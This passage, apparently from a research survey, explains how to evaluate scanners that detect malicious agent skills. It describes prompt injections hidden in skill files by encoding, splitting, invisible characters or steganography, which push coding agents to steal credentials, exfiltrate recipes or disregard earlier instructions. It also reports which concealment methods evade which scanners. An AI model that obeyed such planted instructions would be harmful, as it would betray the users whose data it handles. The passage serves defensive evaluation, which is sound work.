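A crude detector can look excellent if few of the benign samples contain concealed content. Suppose a scanner flags every skill that contains encoded text, and only 40 of 4,000 benign skills contain any. Its recall on encoded malware is 100% and its overall false positive rate is 1%, but it flags every benign skill with encoded text. The evaluator can reveal this flaw by reporting a separate false positive rate for each class of concealment, which requires enough benign skills in each class.

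### SkillTrustBench

Tencent Zhuque Lab, which developed AI-Infra-Guard, built SkillTrustBench with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They started with 62,652 real skills and produced 5,520 test cases by cleaning the data, balancing the categories and inserting attacks. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the project's own paper, describes the cases as real-world artifacts, but many are better described as real skills with artificial attacks inserted.

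| | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3,944: 703 wild, 3,214 generated, 27 from scanners' test suites | 2,863: a mixture of inserted, synthetic and wild attacks |
| Distinct malicious texts | 3,430 | 2,861 |
| Suspicious | No such category | 1,014 |
| Benign | 4,000 popular skills | 1,643, including legitimate skills with risky functions |

The counts for SkillTrustBench and the distinct texts come from Wang and colleagues, with the suspicious cases calculated as the remainder.

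SkillTrustBench has fewer benign skills than malicious ones, but Tencent Zhuque Lab deliberately chose benign skills that are harder to classify. They include administration skills that need a command line, installers that download and run scripts, and development tools that contact outside services. The lab argues that without such skills, a scanner could score well by raising an alert at every dangerous command.

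The suspicious category includes skills with insecure code but no evidence of malicious intent, such as a password written into a script. Benchmarks can differ on whether flagging these skills is correct. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* counts suspicious cases as positives, so a scanner that flags the password gets credit for a correct detection. If the same skill were among MalSkillBench's 4,000 popular skills, flagging it would count as a false positive.

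The leaderboard uses a fixed subset of 556 cases: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. A scanner that flagged every case would have 70% precision. Recall on this subset covers malicious and insecure skills together, so it isn't comparable with recall on MalSkillBench. An evaluator interested only in malicious skills can leave out the suspicious cases and recalculate the results.

### Storage and release

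Most malware does nothing until somebody runs it, but a coding agent may follow a malicious SKILL.md simply because it has read the file. The samples therefore need to be in an encrypted archive, outside any folder that an agent can search. Liu and colleagues kept theirs in storage that only the research team could access, and ran them on isolated machines without real credentials. Wang and colleagues did not run any samples and handled everything as plain data.

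Researchers need the samples to check a result, but attackers can also use them if anyone can download them. Liu and colleagues published their labels and analysis code but provide the complete malicious skills only on request. Applicants must give their institution and research purpose, agree not to redistribute the files, and acknowledge which of the skills are still in circulation. Users must also apply for access to *OpenSkillRisk Dataset*, a collection of 263 malicious or risky skills.

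Such limits are hard to maintain once datasets are combined. Wang and colleagues' public release includes the instruction text of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills, except any that were among the five records withheld from the whole dataset because of sensitive credentials. The complete packages remain restricted, but most of the vulnerabilities in those skills were in SKILL.md, the instruction file. Anyone sharing samples should specify whether the restriction covers the text as well as the scripts.

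Samples may contain real people's passwords or keys. Koc and colleagues removed 387 values that looked like secrets before publishing their data. Deleting a key can remove evidence that a scanner looks for, so it is better to replace the key with a fake value in the same format. If the published version differs from the one tested, the evaluator should publish a hash of each so that others can tell which file produced the result.

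### Disclosure to registries

Researchers should report a malicious skill to the registry without waiting to publish their study, because users remain at risk while the skill is available. They should first save the complete package with its version, address and date, because the registry may delete it. Liu and colleagues sent the registries evidence for all 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious before publication. The registries had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper and later removed or delisted the rest. These registries only index skills on GitHub, so a delisted skill may still be available from its original repository. Researchers should therefore report it to GitHub too.

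A wrong accusation can harm an honest developer. Liu and colleagues withheld developers' names and repository addresses, and left ambiguous cases to the registries. They mention disclosure only for the 157 confirmed skills, not for the 385 with dormant triggers. If those were malware, as the study's appendix calls them, the registries needed to know about them too. Researchers can report such a skill as unconfirmed, quote the condition that would activate it, and ask the registry to investigate.

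## Making obfuscated variants and checking that they still work

Obfuscated and plain samples collected in the wild usually differ in more than their obfuscation. The encoded scripts may come from one campaign and the readable ones from another, with different targets and code. If a detector catches fewer of the encoded scripts, these other differences may be the reason.

Evaluators can avoid this problem with matched pairs, each consisting of a plain sample and an obfuscated version with the same effect. The evaluator changes one thing in the plain sample, then confirms in an isolated environment that the new version still has the harmful effect before giving both versions to the detector.

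### One change at a time

Recipe-scaler, the invented skill that copies a user's recipes to an outside server, could have three variants. One encodes the harmful function, one splits it between SKILL.md and the script, and one triggers it from a session hook. All three keep the same skill name, description, server address and other files. If a detector flags the plain version and misses only the split one, splitting is the likely reason.

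Encoding unavoidably makes a script longer and adds a call that decodes it, and a detector may react to either change. Encoding doesn't require a new file name or a reworded description, so it is worth comparing the two folders line by line before the test to catch unneeded changes like these.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of malicious Python packages, used one tool to rename variables, rearrange control flow and encode strings in 2,069 packages. The changes weren't tested separately, so a drop in a detector's score could come from any of the three. The scores on unobfuscated code are also based on 4,757 packages, so the two sets of scores don't cover the same packages.

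The choice of plain samples can reverse the measured effect of obfuscation. In that study, the false positive rate of Bandit4Mal, a rule-based scanner, fell from more than 70% on plain packages to 56% on obfuscated ones. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports a rise from 11% to 55% for the same scanner and obfuscation tool. The rates on obfuscated packages are nearly the same in both studies, so the opposite results come from the different rates on plain packages.

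MalSkillBench doesn't consist of matched pairs either. Guo and colleagues used each attack example only once when generating skills, to make the collection more varied. Sentry's static scanner caught slightly fewer partial injections than fully camouflaged skills, but the two groups contained different attacks in different skills.

### Confirming the effect

If a change breaks the attack, a detector that passes the sample hasn't missed anything harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 variants no longer work, and a detector flags 70 of the 80 working variants and 5 of the broken ones. Its apparent recall is 75%, but its recall on the working variants is 87.5%. Evaluators should confirm that each variant still works before they run any detector, because otherwise they may check variants with surprising verdicts more strictly than those with expected ones.

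Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, tested whether Windows programs behave the same after packing. They packed 50,724 programs with nine existing tools and one of their own, which gave 341,444 packed versions. They then ran the programs in an isolated environment and compared each packed version's network activity, changes to files and settings, and calls to Windows functions with those of its original. The behaviour stayed the same in 94.56% of cases.

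MalSkillBench checks whether each skill has the effects expected of it, such as reading a particular file or contacting a particular address. Guo and colleagues installed each skill in a container with a coding agent and gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose. They recorded the agent's replies and the system calls of every process it started. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection.

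The researchers then used fixed rules to search the record for the expected effects. They also had a language model judge whether each effect had occurred and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. A skill passed if a rule matched or the model's confidence was at least 0.7. If it failed, the generator received the reason and tried again, up to three times. The researchers discarded the sample if it still failed.

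For code, this is strong evidence. Half of the verified code-injection skills had at least seven matches in the record, including files opened, commands run and addresses contacted. For prompt injection, both the rules and the model checked only the agent's reply. That makes sense when the injection is meant to slant an answer, but 360 of the 1,300 verified prompt injections told the agent to do something on the computer, such as steal credentials. An agent can claim to have uploaded a file without doing so, and the system calls would show whether it did.

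Guo and colleagues accepted a skill that no rule matched only if the model's confidence reached 0.7. Their finding that confidence exceeded 0.7 for 99.7% of the accepted prompt injections therefore mostly follows from the threshold, and gives little support to their conclusion that these were not borderline cases. The median confidence of 0.97 is more informative, although the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Human judgements of samples just above and below 0.7 would show whether the threshold is in the right place.

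The human review covered 300 accepted skills, 100 for each attack vector, and the reviewers had both the files and the system-call records. They found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3% in each vector. The researchers didn't report a similar review of the 543 rejected candidates, so it is unknown how many of those worked. Outside researchers haven't checked them either. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* rechecked MalSkillBench's wild skills and confirmed 148 of 193 as malicious after removing duplicates, but accepted the labels of the generated skills without rechecking them.

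In a matched pair, the obfuscated variant has to reproduce every harmful effect of the plain version. MalSkillBench's test is not strict enough to check this, because a skill could pass with only one confirmed effect. A variant of recipe-scaler could pass by reading the recipes even if it no longer sent them anywhere.

The effect must also come from the skill, since an agent might open a file of access keys even without a malicious instruction. The testing method in *SkillSentry* (2026) checks for this by giving the agent the same task twice, once with the skill and once without it. An evaluator can add a third run with the obfuscated version. Agents don't always act the same way, so it is better to run each version several times and record the share of runs in which the effect appears.

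### Yields and refusals

Guo and colleagues verified 3,214 of 3,757 candidates, or 85.6%. The share depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Kind of attack | Candidates | Verified | Yield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code injection | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Mixed | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| Prompt injection, all | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
| Prompt injection aimed at the computer | 408 | 360 | 88.2% |
| Prompt injection aimed at the agent's reasoning | 1,306 | 940 | 72.0% |

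The lowest yield for any single behaviour was 63.3%, for instructions that tell the agent to disregard its earlier instructions.

These yields are roughly success rates for code injection and mixed attacks, but not for prompt injection. In that case, the language model decided whether the agent had followed the instruction, noticed it and refused, or behaved normally, and the first two outcomes both counted as a pass. Guo and colleagues reasoned that a refusal shows that the skill contains something a well-behaved agent objects to.

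That is a fair reason to label the skill malicious, but very different sets of skills can then have the same yield. The yield is 90% whether an agent follows 80 of 100 instructions and refuses ten, or follows ten and refuses 80. In MalSkillBench, 41 of the 42 prompt injections that asked for higher privileges passed, a higher rate than for code that raises privileges directly. The agent may have obeyed nearly all of them, or recognised and refused many, but Guo and colleagues don't report the two outcomes separately.

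Refused instructions are also easier for some detectors to catch. A language model has already recognised each one as hostile, so a classifier built on a language model will probably recognise it too. Suppose an agent followed 60 of 100 verified instructions and refused 40. A classifier that catches 60% of the followed instructions and 95% of the refused ones has an overall recall of 74%, but only 60% on the instructions that worked. Evaluators can avoid this inflated figure by recording all three outcomes and calculating recall separately for the instructions that the agent followed. The choice of agent also matters, since another agent might follow instructions that this one refused.

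### Hiding an instruction and having it followed

An encoded script is as likely to run as the original if it decodes correctly, but a text instruction works only if the agent's model recognizes it as an instruction to follow. Obfuscation that hides the instruction from a detector can therefore hide it from the agent too, especially if the detector uses a similar model.

The yields for the three text strategies fit this explanation. Full camouflage yielded 89.7%, partial injection 74.3%, and the steganographic strategy 62.5%. In partial injection, the benign text around the hostile sentences can weaken their effect.

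Refusals counted as passes, so the agent followed at most 62.5% of the steganographic candidates. The other 37.5% had no confirmed effect, not even a refusal. The yields are better evidence of how often an instruction gets any response. They can't show which strategy the agent obeyed most often, because an agent may refuse a plainly worded sentence more often than a hidden one.

The strategies may differ more than their final yields do, because each candidate had up to four tries. If every try had the same independent chance of passing, a final yield of 62.5% would mean a 22% chance per try, compared with 43% for full camouflage. The tries were not actually independent, since the generator learned from each failure, but retries still narrow the gap in final yields.

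Guo and colleagues argue that, because every candidate went through the same procedure, the differences come from the attacks themselves. This doesn't quite follow, because the same generator may be good at writing a persuasive document and bad at placing invisible characters correctly. Some of its failures could be poor samples of a technique that works well when implemented properly. An evaluator can measure more directly how much obfuscation weakens an attack by starting with a plain instruction that the agent follows, then hiding that instruction and changing nothing else.

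The trade-off also affects how to interpret a drop in recall. Suppose an agent follows a plain instruction in 90% of runs and a detector catches 80% of the skills that contain it. If following and detection are independent, the attack succeeds undetected 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). Now suppose hiding the instruction lowers recall to 60%, but the agent follows the hidden version in only 40% of runs. The attack then succeeds undetected 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the user is slightly safer even though the detector catches less. In practice, following and detection are probably related, as they were in the LLMail-Inject contest, where emails that escaped detection triggered the email tool much less often than those that a defence detected.

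### Samples that drop out

Discarding variants that don't work is necessary, but it changes the mix of strategies in the test set. The yields of the three text strategies average 75.5%, close to the 75.8% yield for prompt injection overall, so Guo and colleagues probably generated about the same number of candidates for each. If so, full camouflage would make up about 40% of the prompt injections left after verification, and the steganographic strategy about 28%. Overall recall for prompt injection therefore gives the best-hidden instructions less weight than the researchers planned.

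The steganographic samples that passed verification may also be unrepresentative. If an agent was more likely to react to instructions that were less well hidden, verification removed more of the better hidden ones, and a detector that reads text much as the agent does will catch the remaining samples more easily.

Aghakhani and colleagues had such losses because none of the existing packing tools could handle every program. One tool packed 89% of the malicious programs but only 31% of the benign ones. Its failures on benign programs were concentrated among those with traces of a common archive format, and it packed only 181 of the 6,717 in the original collection. The classifier relied heavily on these traces, which appeared in far fewer malicious programs (1,269).

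When the researchers trained the classifier on programs from the other tools and tested it on this tool's output, it flagged 43.65% of the benign programs. For six of the nine tools, the same test gave rates between 5% and 18%. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the high rate to the missing archive traces, so that rate depended largely on which programs the tool could pack.

If a variant fails, the evaluator should also exclude its plain partner from that comparison. With several variants of each skill, there are two reasonable options. Comparing encoding with splitting only on skills where both variants work keeps the skills the same, but leaves out attacks that are easily broken. Reporting each class on all its working pairs uses more data, but the classes then cover different skills. Either way, listing each failure with its class of concealment and the reason lets others judge what is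 missing. "Calculating and comparing detection rates" covers the statistics for paired results.

### Obfuscated benign controls

Testing a detector on benign skills that already contain encoded text can reveal whether it flags all obfuscation. For a closer comparison, the evaluator applies the same obfuscation to benign samples as to malicious ones, confirms that the benign samples still work, and counts how many of them the detector flags.

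Detectors that flag all obfuscation, malicious or not, were already a problem with packed programs. Software companies also pack their products, for instance to protect them from copying, but most packed files in the training data of early classifiers were malicious. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) tested whether classifiers had learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware, by packing benign and malicious files with the same tool and scanning them again.

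Aghakhani and colleagues reproduced the mistake deliberately by training a classifier on unpacked benign programs and packed malicious ones. On new samples of the same two kinds, it missed 3.82% of the malicious programs and flagged 2.64% of the benign ones. But it flagged 23.40% of packed benign programs. An evaluation without packed benign programs would not have revealed the problem.

The benign and malicious programs also need to be packed with the same tools. In another experiment, the researchers packed the benign training programs with four tools and the malicious ones with the other five, then swapped the tools for the test. The classifier had learned to recognise the tools, so its accuracy was only between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how the tools were divided. An evaluator who encodes malicious skills with one tool and collects benign skills that somebody else encoded risks the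 same problem.

Commercial products had the same weakness. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed programs to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six engines that used machine learning on unexecuted files. For programs packed with one commercial tool, the results were:

| Engine | Packed benign programs flagged | Packed malicious programs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 81.5% | 81.7% |
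| 2 | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| 6 | 91.1% | 91.2% |

The sixth engine barely distinguished malicious programs from benign ones, but a test with only malicious programs would have missed this and shown a recall of 91%. For every engine and every packing tool in the study, the shares of malicious and benign programs flagged were within two percentage points of each other.

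Language models can make the same mistake. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, GPT-4.1 classified 96.72% of plain Python packages correctly but only 68.58% of obfuscated ones. It wrongly flagged 637 of the 1,019 obfuscated benign packages (63%) as malicious. The accuracy figure implies that it missed about 13 of the 1,050 obfuscated malicious packages, a recall of nearly 99%. If the test had included only malicious packages, obfuscation would have seemed to have almost no effect on the model's performance.

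Obfuscating benign and malicious samples in the same way stops a classifier from using obfuscation itself to tell them apart, but can leave other shortcuts. Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted whole programs with their own tool, which hid almost everything about the contents, and a classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy. It mainly used the files' size and randomness, because the benign programs in the collection were larger. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) also packed every benign and malicious sample, and found that its classifier relied on traces of digital certificates and on text strings rather than on what the programs did. Benign controls should therefore match the malicious samples in size, subject and structure as well as in obfuscation.

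Guo and colleagues describe their 4,000 benign skills as matched, but they chose these skills for their popularity and didn't obfuscate them. The generator modelled each malicious skill on a real one from a pool of 3,458, borrowing its name, description and structure, so that real skill would be a closer match. An evaluator could obfuscate a harmless function in it and test it alongside the malicious version.

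A marketplace's false positive rate depends on how often honest authors use each kind of concealment, so the rate on obfuscated benign controls doesn't measure it. In the data that Aghakhani and colleagues obtained from a security company, up to half of the benign programs were packed, so a detector that flagged all packing would have been unusable. Honest authors probably have far less reason to give an agent instructions in invisible characters, so a detector that flags all such instructions may cause few false alarms. Evaluators should therefore report the rate on obfuscated controls separately from the rate on ordinary benign skills.

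## Testing static scanners

A static scanner with fixed rules should give the same verdict every time it reads the same files, so one run per sample is normally enough. Two evaluators can still report different recall for the same scanner and samples if they use different rules, let the scanner inspect different files or count different warnings as detections. They should make these choices before the run, when they don't yet know which would make the scanner look better.

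### Settings to fix before the run

A version number may not be enough to identify a scanner's rules, because some scanners download updates when they run. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tested four scanners in static mode on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. The researchers recorded each scanner's version and switched off automatic threat updates in one, SkillScan-Security. This makes the test repeatable, but users who leave updates on may get better recall. ClawHub offers its engine only as a service, so the researchers rebuilt it from a fixed version of the source code. They rescanned six skills whose official reports came from that version, and the rebuilt engine reached the same decision on all six.

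Hosted services such as VirusTotal and Snyk Agent Scan can change without notice. An evaluator can't keep their rules constant, but can record the date and save the full response. Both versions in a matched pair should go to the service on the same day, because an update between the two scans could look like an effect of obfuscation.

Scanners may also skip files because of their type, size or character encoding. In four of the misses in that study, the scanner skipped the file with the malicious content because it was too large or wasn't valid text. Obfuscation can accidentally push a file over the size limit, since encoding usually makes a script longer. An evaluator can find out which types of file a scanner inspects by adding a harmless line that triggers one of its rules to a file of each type and checking which ones it reports. A skipped malicious file should count as a miss because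 the user receives no warning, but it needs a separate label because a better rule would not have helped.

The alert threshold determines which findings count as a detection. For Cisco's Skill Scanner, the researchers counted a skill as flagged if it had at least one finding of high or critical severity. By this standard, the scanner missed 566 malicious skills, but it reported the harmful behaviour in 134 of them at a lower severity. Counting those 134 as detections would raise its recall from 36.1% to 51.2%, but would also raise the false positive rate, since low-severity findings are common in benign skills. For example, SkillScan-Security's warning about undeclared network access appeared in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones.

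The threshold should be the same for plain and obfuscated samples. Publishing the individual findings also helps, because obfuscation may lower a finding's severity without removing it.

Failed scans can affect recall even more. SkillScan-Security failed to scan 53 of the 886 malicious skills and none of the benign ones. The researchers left these failures out, which gives a recall of 85.1%, but counting them as misses lowers it to 80.0%. The published rates for each dataset imply that 51 of the failures were among the 150 malicious skills from SkillTrustBench, where counting them as misses lowers recall from 96.0% to 63.3%. Some of the failures may have been timeouts, because the researchers stopped each scan after 60 seconds and this scanner took 25 seconds on average.

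If a marketplace publishes skills whose scans fail, a failed scan of a malicious skill has the same result as a miss. If it holds them for review, it protects users but delays the benign skills among them. Evaluators can report recall with failures counted as misses and again with failures counted as detections, and give the number of failures for malicious and benign skills separately.

### Results on MalSkillBench

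Guo and colleagues ran the latest release of each scanner with the rules supplied. The table shows six of the scanners that they classed as static or multi-engine:

| Scanner | Recall | Benign flagged (of 4,000) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static mode | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% | 78.5% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static mode | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% | 67.3% |
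| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% | 28.5% |

Snyk's and Sentry's scanners each missed 2,814 malicious skills, but Sentry's scanner flagged nearly seven times as many benign ones. Skill Security Scan flagged benign skills more than twice as often as malicious ones, so in this test the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than the skills it didn't flag.

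Guo and colleagues don't say how many antivirus engines had to flag a skill for VirusTotal's result to count as a detection, or how they treated failed scans. Their accuracy figures cover all 7,944 skills, so they must have counted any failed scan as a verdict, most likely "benign".

Cisco's scanner had similar overall results in the two studies. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reports a recall of 36.1% and a false positive rate of 12.0%, with an optional data-flow analysis switched on. But the scanner's recall ranged from 0% to 74.7% across that study's seven datasets. It detected none of the 100 skills in one dataset, which were made by inserting hostile instructions into ordinary skills, 67 of them without an added script. A different mix of datasets would have produced a very different overall recall, so the close agreement between the studies may be partly luck.

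### Recall by placement

In MalSkillBench's generated samples, recall varied with where the malicious content was and how the attacker inserted it. Cisco's static mode did best when text and script formed a chain. It caught 77.3% of the skills in which SKILL.md has the agent download a file that a bundled script then runs, and 71.6% of those in which the agent instead fetches content into memory for the script.

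Its recall was below 21% on all three text strategies, including partial injection, where Sentry's static mode caught only 5.1%.

A static rule can detect an attack only if the part of the file it checks contains an explicit sign of that attack. A download-and-execute chain has several such signs, including a web address, a command that fetches a file and a call that runs it. A hostile sentence or a false statement of purpose may have none. A rule broad enough to match a sentence recommending one supplier over another, for example, would also match many harmless instructions.

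Static scanners can also miss attacks that contain code. Cisco's static mode caught 46.9% of the code injections in MalSkillBench, compared with 72.0% of the mixed attacks. It did better on some behaviours than others, and caught about 70% of the skills that opened a remote connection to give an attacker control of the computer.

The researchers in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examined every miss by their four static scanners and assigned each a cause. They counted a skill once for every scanner that missed it, which gave 1,935 misses:

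| Cause | Misses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule matched the malicious code or command | 1,120 | 57.9% |
| The attack was an instruction in ordinary language | 482 | 24.9% |
| The scanner reported the behaviour but rated it too low to block | 310 | 16.0% |
| The skill's "malicious" label was wrong | 19 | 1.0% |
| The scanner skipped the file | 4 | 0.2% |

Ordinary language therefore accounts for about a quarter of the misses. In more than half, the skill contained something a rule could have matched, but the scanner had no suitable rule. ClawHub's engine contributed 628 of these 1,120 misses. It flagged only 7.4% of the malicious skills and none of the benign ones. Excluding ClawHub's engine, missing rules account for 44% of the misses, ordinary language for 28% and low severity for 27%. Vendors could add rules for the uncovered code, though broader rules would probably flag more benign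 skills too.

The wrong labels came from six skills. Four of them contained invisible characters that hid no instruction, so the scanners correctly passed them. A test that labels any hidden text as malicious will count those passes as misses.

The difference between the download-and-execute chain and the text strategies can't be attributed to obfuscation alone, because the samples also do different things. All the mixed attacks perform actions on the computer, but 940 of the 1,300 verified prompt injections manipulate the agent's reasoning instead.

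Suppose a scanner catches 50% of the samples that act on the computer and 5% of those that manipulate reasoning, wherever the attacker places them. Its recall would be 50% on the mixed attacks and

(360 × 50% + 940 × 5%) / 1,300 = 17.5%

on the prompt injections. The gap would be more than 32 percentage points even though placement had no effect. A fairer comparison would include only the nine behaviours that both vectors can deliver and report recall for each behaviour separately. Even then, the attacks would not be identical, so measuring the effect of obfuscation still requires matched pairs.

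### SkillsMetric's results by attack type

*SkillsMetric* reports results for its own five-stage scanner on 2,266 labelled skills, of which 2,000 were benign. The scanner gives each skill a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score of 25 or more as a detection. The detection counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack type | Samples | Detected | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
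| **Code level** | | | |
| Plaintext command | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 13 | 44.8% |
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 26 | 92.9% |
| Steganography | 28 | 26 | 92.9% |
| RSA encryption | 28 | 25 | 89.3% |
| XOR encoding | 19 | 13 | 68.4% |
| Remote script | 29 | 8 | 27.6% |
| Binary execution | 19 | 8 | 42.1% |
| **System level** | | | |
| Host destruction | 11 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Persistence backdoor | 11 | 7 | 63.6% |
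| Manipulation of the environment | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Abuse of resources | 6 | 4 | 66.7% |
| **Semantic level** | | | |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |
| Social engineering | 3 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Split module | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Supply chain | 2 | 2 | 100.0% |

The scanner detected 166 of the 266 malicious skills, a recall of 62.4%. Its precision of 63.4% implies that it also flagged about 96 (4.8%) of the benign skills.

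The effect of obfuscation on detection varied by method. The scanner caught a far smaller share of encoded payloads than of plaintext commands, but a slightly larger share of samples that used steganography or RSA encryption. Those two methods can leave statistical traces that one of the scanner's stages checks for. Recall across all four types of disguised code was 74.0% (77 of 104), not far below the 82.8% for plaintext commands. Reporting only that combined figure would have obscured the low recall on encoded payloads.

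These samples are not matched pairs, and most of the groups are small. The difference between plaintext commands and encoded payloads is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between plaintext commands and steganography could easily be. The rates for social engineering, split modules and supply-chain attacks come from two or three samples each, which is far too few to generalize from.

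Some of the worst results had little to do with obfuscation. The scanner missed all 11 attacks that destroyed files or damaged their permissions, because they used standard commands that also appear in legitimate clean-up scripts. It also caught few of the remote scripts, whose harmful content may not be in the package at all. The prompt injections it did detect contained blocks of code, which supports the explanation that static rules need an explicit sign to detect an attack.

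The researchers chose the threshold from the scores of 138,133 real skills, so the malicious test samples didn't influence the choice. At that threshold, the scanner flagged 1.75% of the real skills. But this large scan covered only SKILL.md, while the labelled test also included scripts, where benign code can trigger more rules. Of the 2,000 benign skills in the test, 1,600 had no scripts. If all the false positives came from the other 400, the false positive rate for benign skills with scripts would be 24%. Reporting the two groups separately would show the actual rate.

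The results may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers set the weights of the five stages partly by examining how each stage scored the malicious samples.

The study gives a second precision figure, 89.4%, from cross-validation, in which researchers divide the samples into groups and test on each in turn. Recall was almost unchanged at 62.2%, so this would mean about 20 false positives instead of 96. A scanner with fixed weights and a fixed threshold makes the same errors however the samples are grouped, so the two figures probably come from different thresholds or different samples, and combining them could be misleading.

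### VirusTotal on SkillVetBench

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, tested VirusTotal and other detectors on SkillVetBench, their benchmark of 78 ClawHub skills that they describe as confirmed malicious and 22 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged 15 of the malicious skills (19.2%) and two of the benign ones. It flagged 9 of the 27 skills in the command-injection category and none of the 19 in the prompt-injection category.

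All 15 detections were verdicts of "suspicious". If the researchers had counted only verdicts of "malicious", VirusTotal's recall would have been zero.

The result for prompt injection fits the pattern in MalSkillBench, but 19 samples are too few for a precise estimate. Even with zero detections, the true recall could be as high as about 17% at the 95% confidence level.

The labels are a bigger problem. Hossain and colleagues define the prompt-injection category as skills that treat outside content, such as a web page, as instructions to the agent. That definition could cover both a skill that attacks its own user and a carelessly written one that an attacker might exploit. An antivirus engine would have little reason to flag the second kind. The researchers' own system judged only six of the 78 skills "malicious", a verdict that required evidence of harm from running the skill, and none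 of the six was in the prompt-injection category. The test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that VirusTotal did not warn about this type of risk.

A companion paper, *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), reports a recall of 33% and a precision of 100% for VirusTotal on the full set of 100 skills, but these figures cover only command injection. The counts for all categories give a recall of 19.2% and a precision of 88.2% (15 of 17).

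### Tests that obfuscate existing samples

None of these three benchmarks measures how obfuscating a sample changes a scanner's verdict on it. Researchers began testing Android anti-malware products against obfuscation long before agent skills existed. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (2018) describes a 2013 test in which commercial products offered little resistance to common obfuscation techniques. A later large-scale experiment found that the products had improved, but that obfuscation still affected every detection tool that claimed to withstand it.

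In 2018, Hammad, Garcia and Malek published another large-scale study of how code obfuscation affects both the obfuscated apps and anti-malware products. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) lists the study in its bibliography.

*Cloak and Detonate* (July 2026) found that existing scanners for agent skills were easy to evade with changes that preserved a skill's harmful effect.

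*SkillSentry* also tested detectors on malicious skills after four kinds of change that preserved their harmful behaviour, and some scanners no longer detected the skills once their code had changed. SkillSpector, a hybrid scanner from NVIDIA that can also run on its rules alone, still caught every malicious skill. But it also flagged 80% to 93% of the benign ones, so its perfect recall is poor evidence that it could tell obfuscated malicious skills from benign ones.

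## Testing language-model classifiers

A language-model classifier can catch a hostile instruction that no static rule covers. Its verdict depends on the model, the prompt and how much of the skill fits into the input, and may change between runs on the same files. Evaluators therefore have more settings to record than with a static scanner, and more possible explanations for each miss.

### How obfuscation affects a model's reading

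Before a model can classify a skill, other software has to assemble its input. If the skill is too long, that software may cut off the end or leave out whole files, so the model never receives the harmful part. Encoding can cause this by making the skill longer.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An invisible or look-alike character can break a familiar word into an unusual sequence of tokens that the model may not recognise.

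A model given an encoded script may decode a short string in a common encoding but not a longer one, or it may report contents that aren't in the script.

A model can also decode everything correctly but misjudge the purpose. For example, a classifier might decode the harmful function in recipe-scaler, the invented skill that copies a user's recipes to an outside server, and conclude that the function makes backups.

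### Finding the cause of a miss

To find out why a classifier missed a sample, an evaluator needs the exact input that the model received, every finding with its severity, the result of any later review, and the final verdict. Control samples then help to confirm the cause:

| Cause | What to look for in the logs | Control sample |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated input | The harmful part is missing from the saved input | A shorter skill with the same harmful part |
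| Unusual tokens | The text is in the input, but the findings misquote or ignore it | The same skill with ordinary characters |
| Failure to decode | The findings mention encoded data but not its contents, or get them wrong | The same skill with the script decoded |
| Wrong judgement of purpose | A finding describes the harmful step correctly, but the verdict is benign | The plain version, which the classifier should also miss |

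The controls are better evidence of why a classifier missed a script than the model's own explanation, which may not reflect how it reached the verdict. If a classifier repeatedly flags the decoded script and misses the encoded one, decoding is the likely problem.

Evaluators also need a benign skill with the same encoding, because some detectors flag content they can't read. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* traced 6% of the findings behind false positives to incomplete inspection. Cisco's scanner has a rule that rates poor coverage as high severity. If that rule flags an obfuscated malicious skill, recall goes up even though the scanner never found the harmful step.

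The same study compared the logs of four detectors with the harmful content in each skill they missed. Skill-vetter, the only one not yet described here, is itself an agent skill that guides a coding agent through a security review. The counts combine results with three models, so one skill can appear up to three times:

| Detector | Misses | Recognised the harm but did not block | Did not identify the harm | Wrong label |
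|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, model mode | 200 | 119 | 66 | 15 |
| SkillSpector, model mode | 454 | 312 | 134 | 8 |
| Skill-vetter | 177 | 151 | 16 | 10 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 412 | 352 | 47 | 13 |

The detectors had identified the harm in 78% of these misses, excluding those with wrong labels. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope and dropped another 29 from its final report without explanation. In 19 cases, skill-vetter advised users to fix a problem before installing the skill but did not block the skill.

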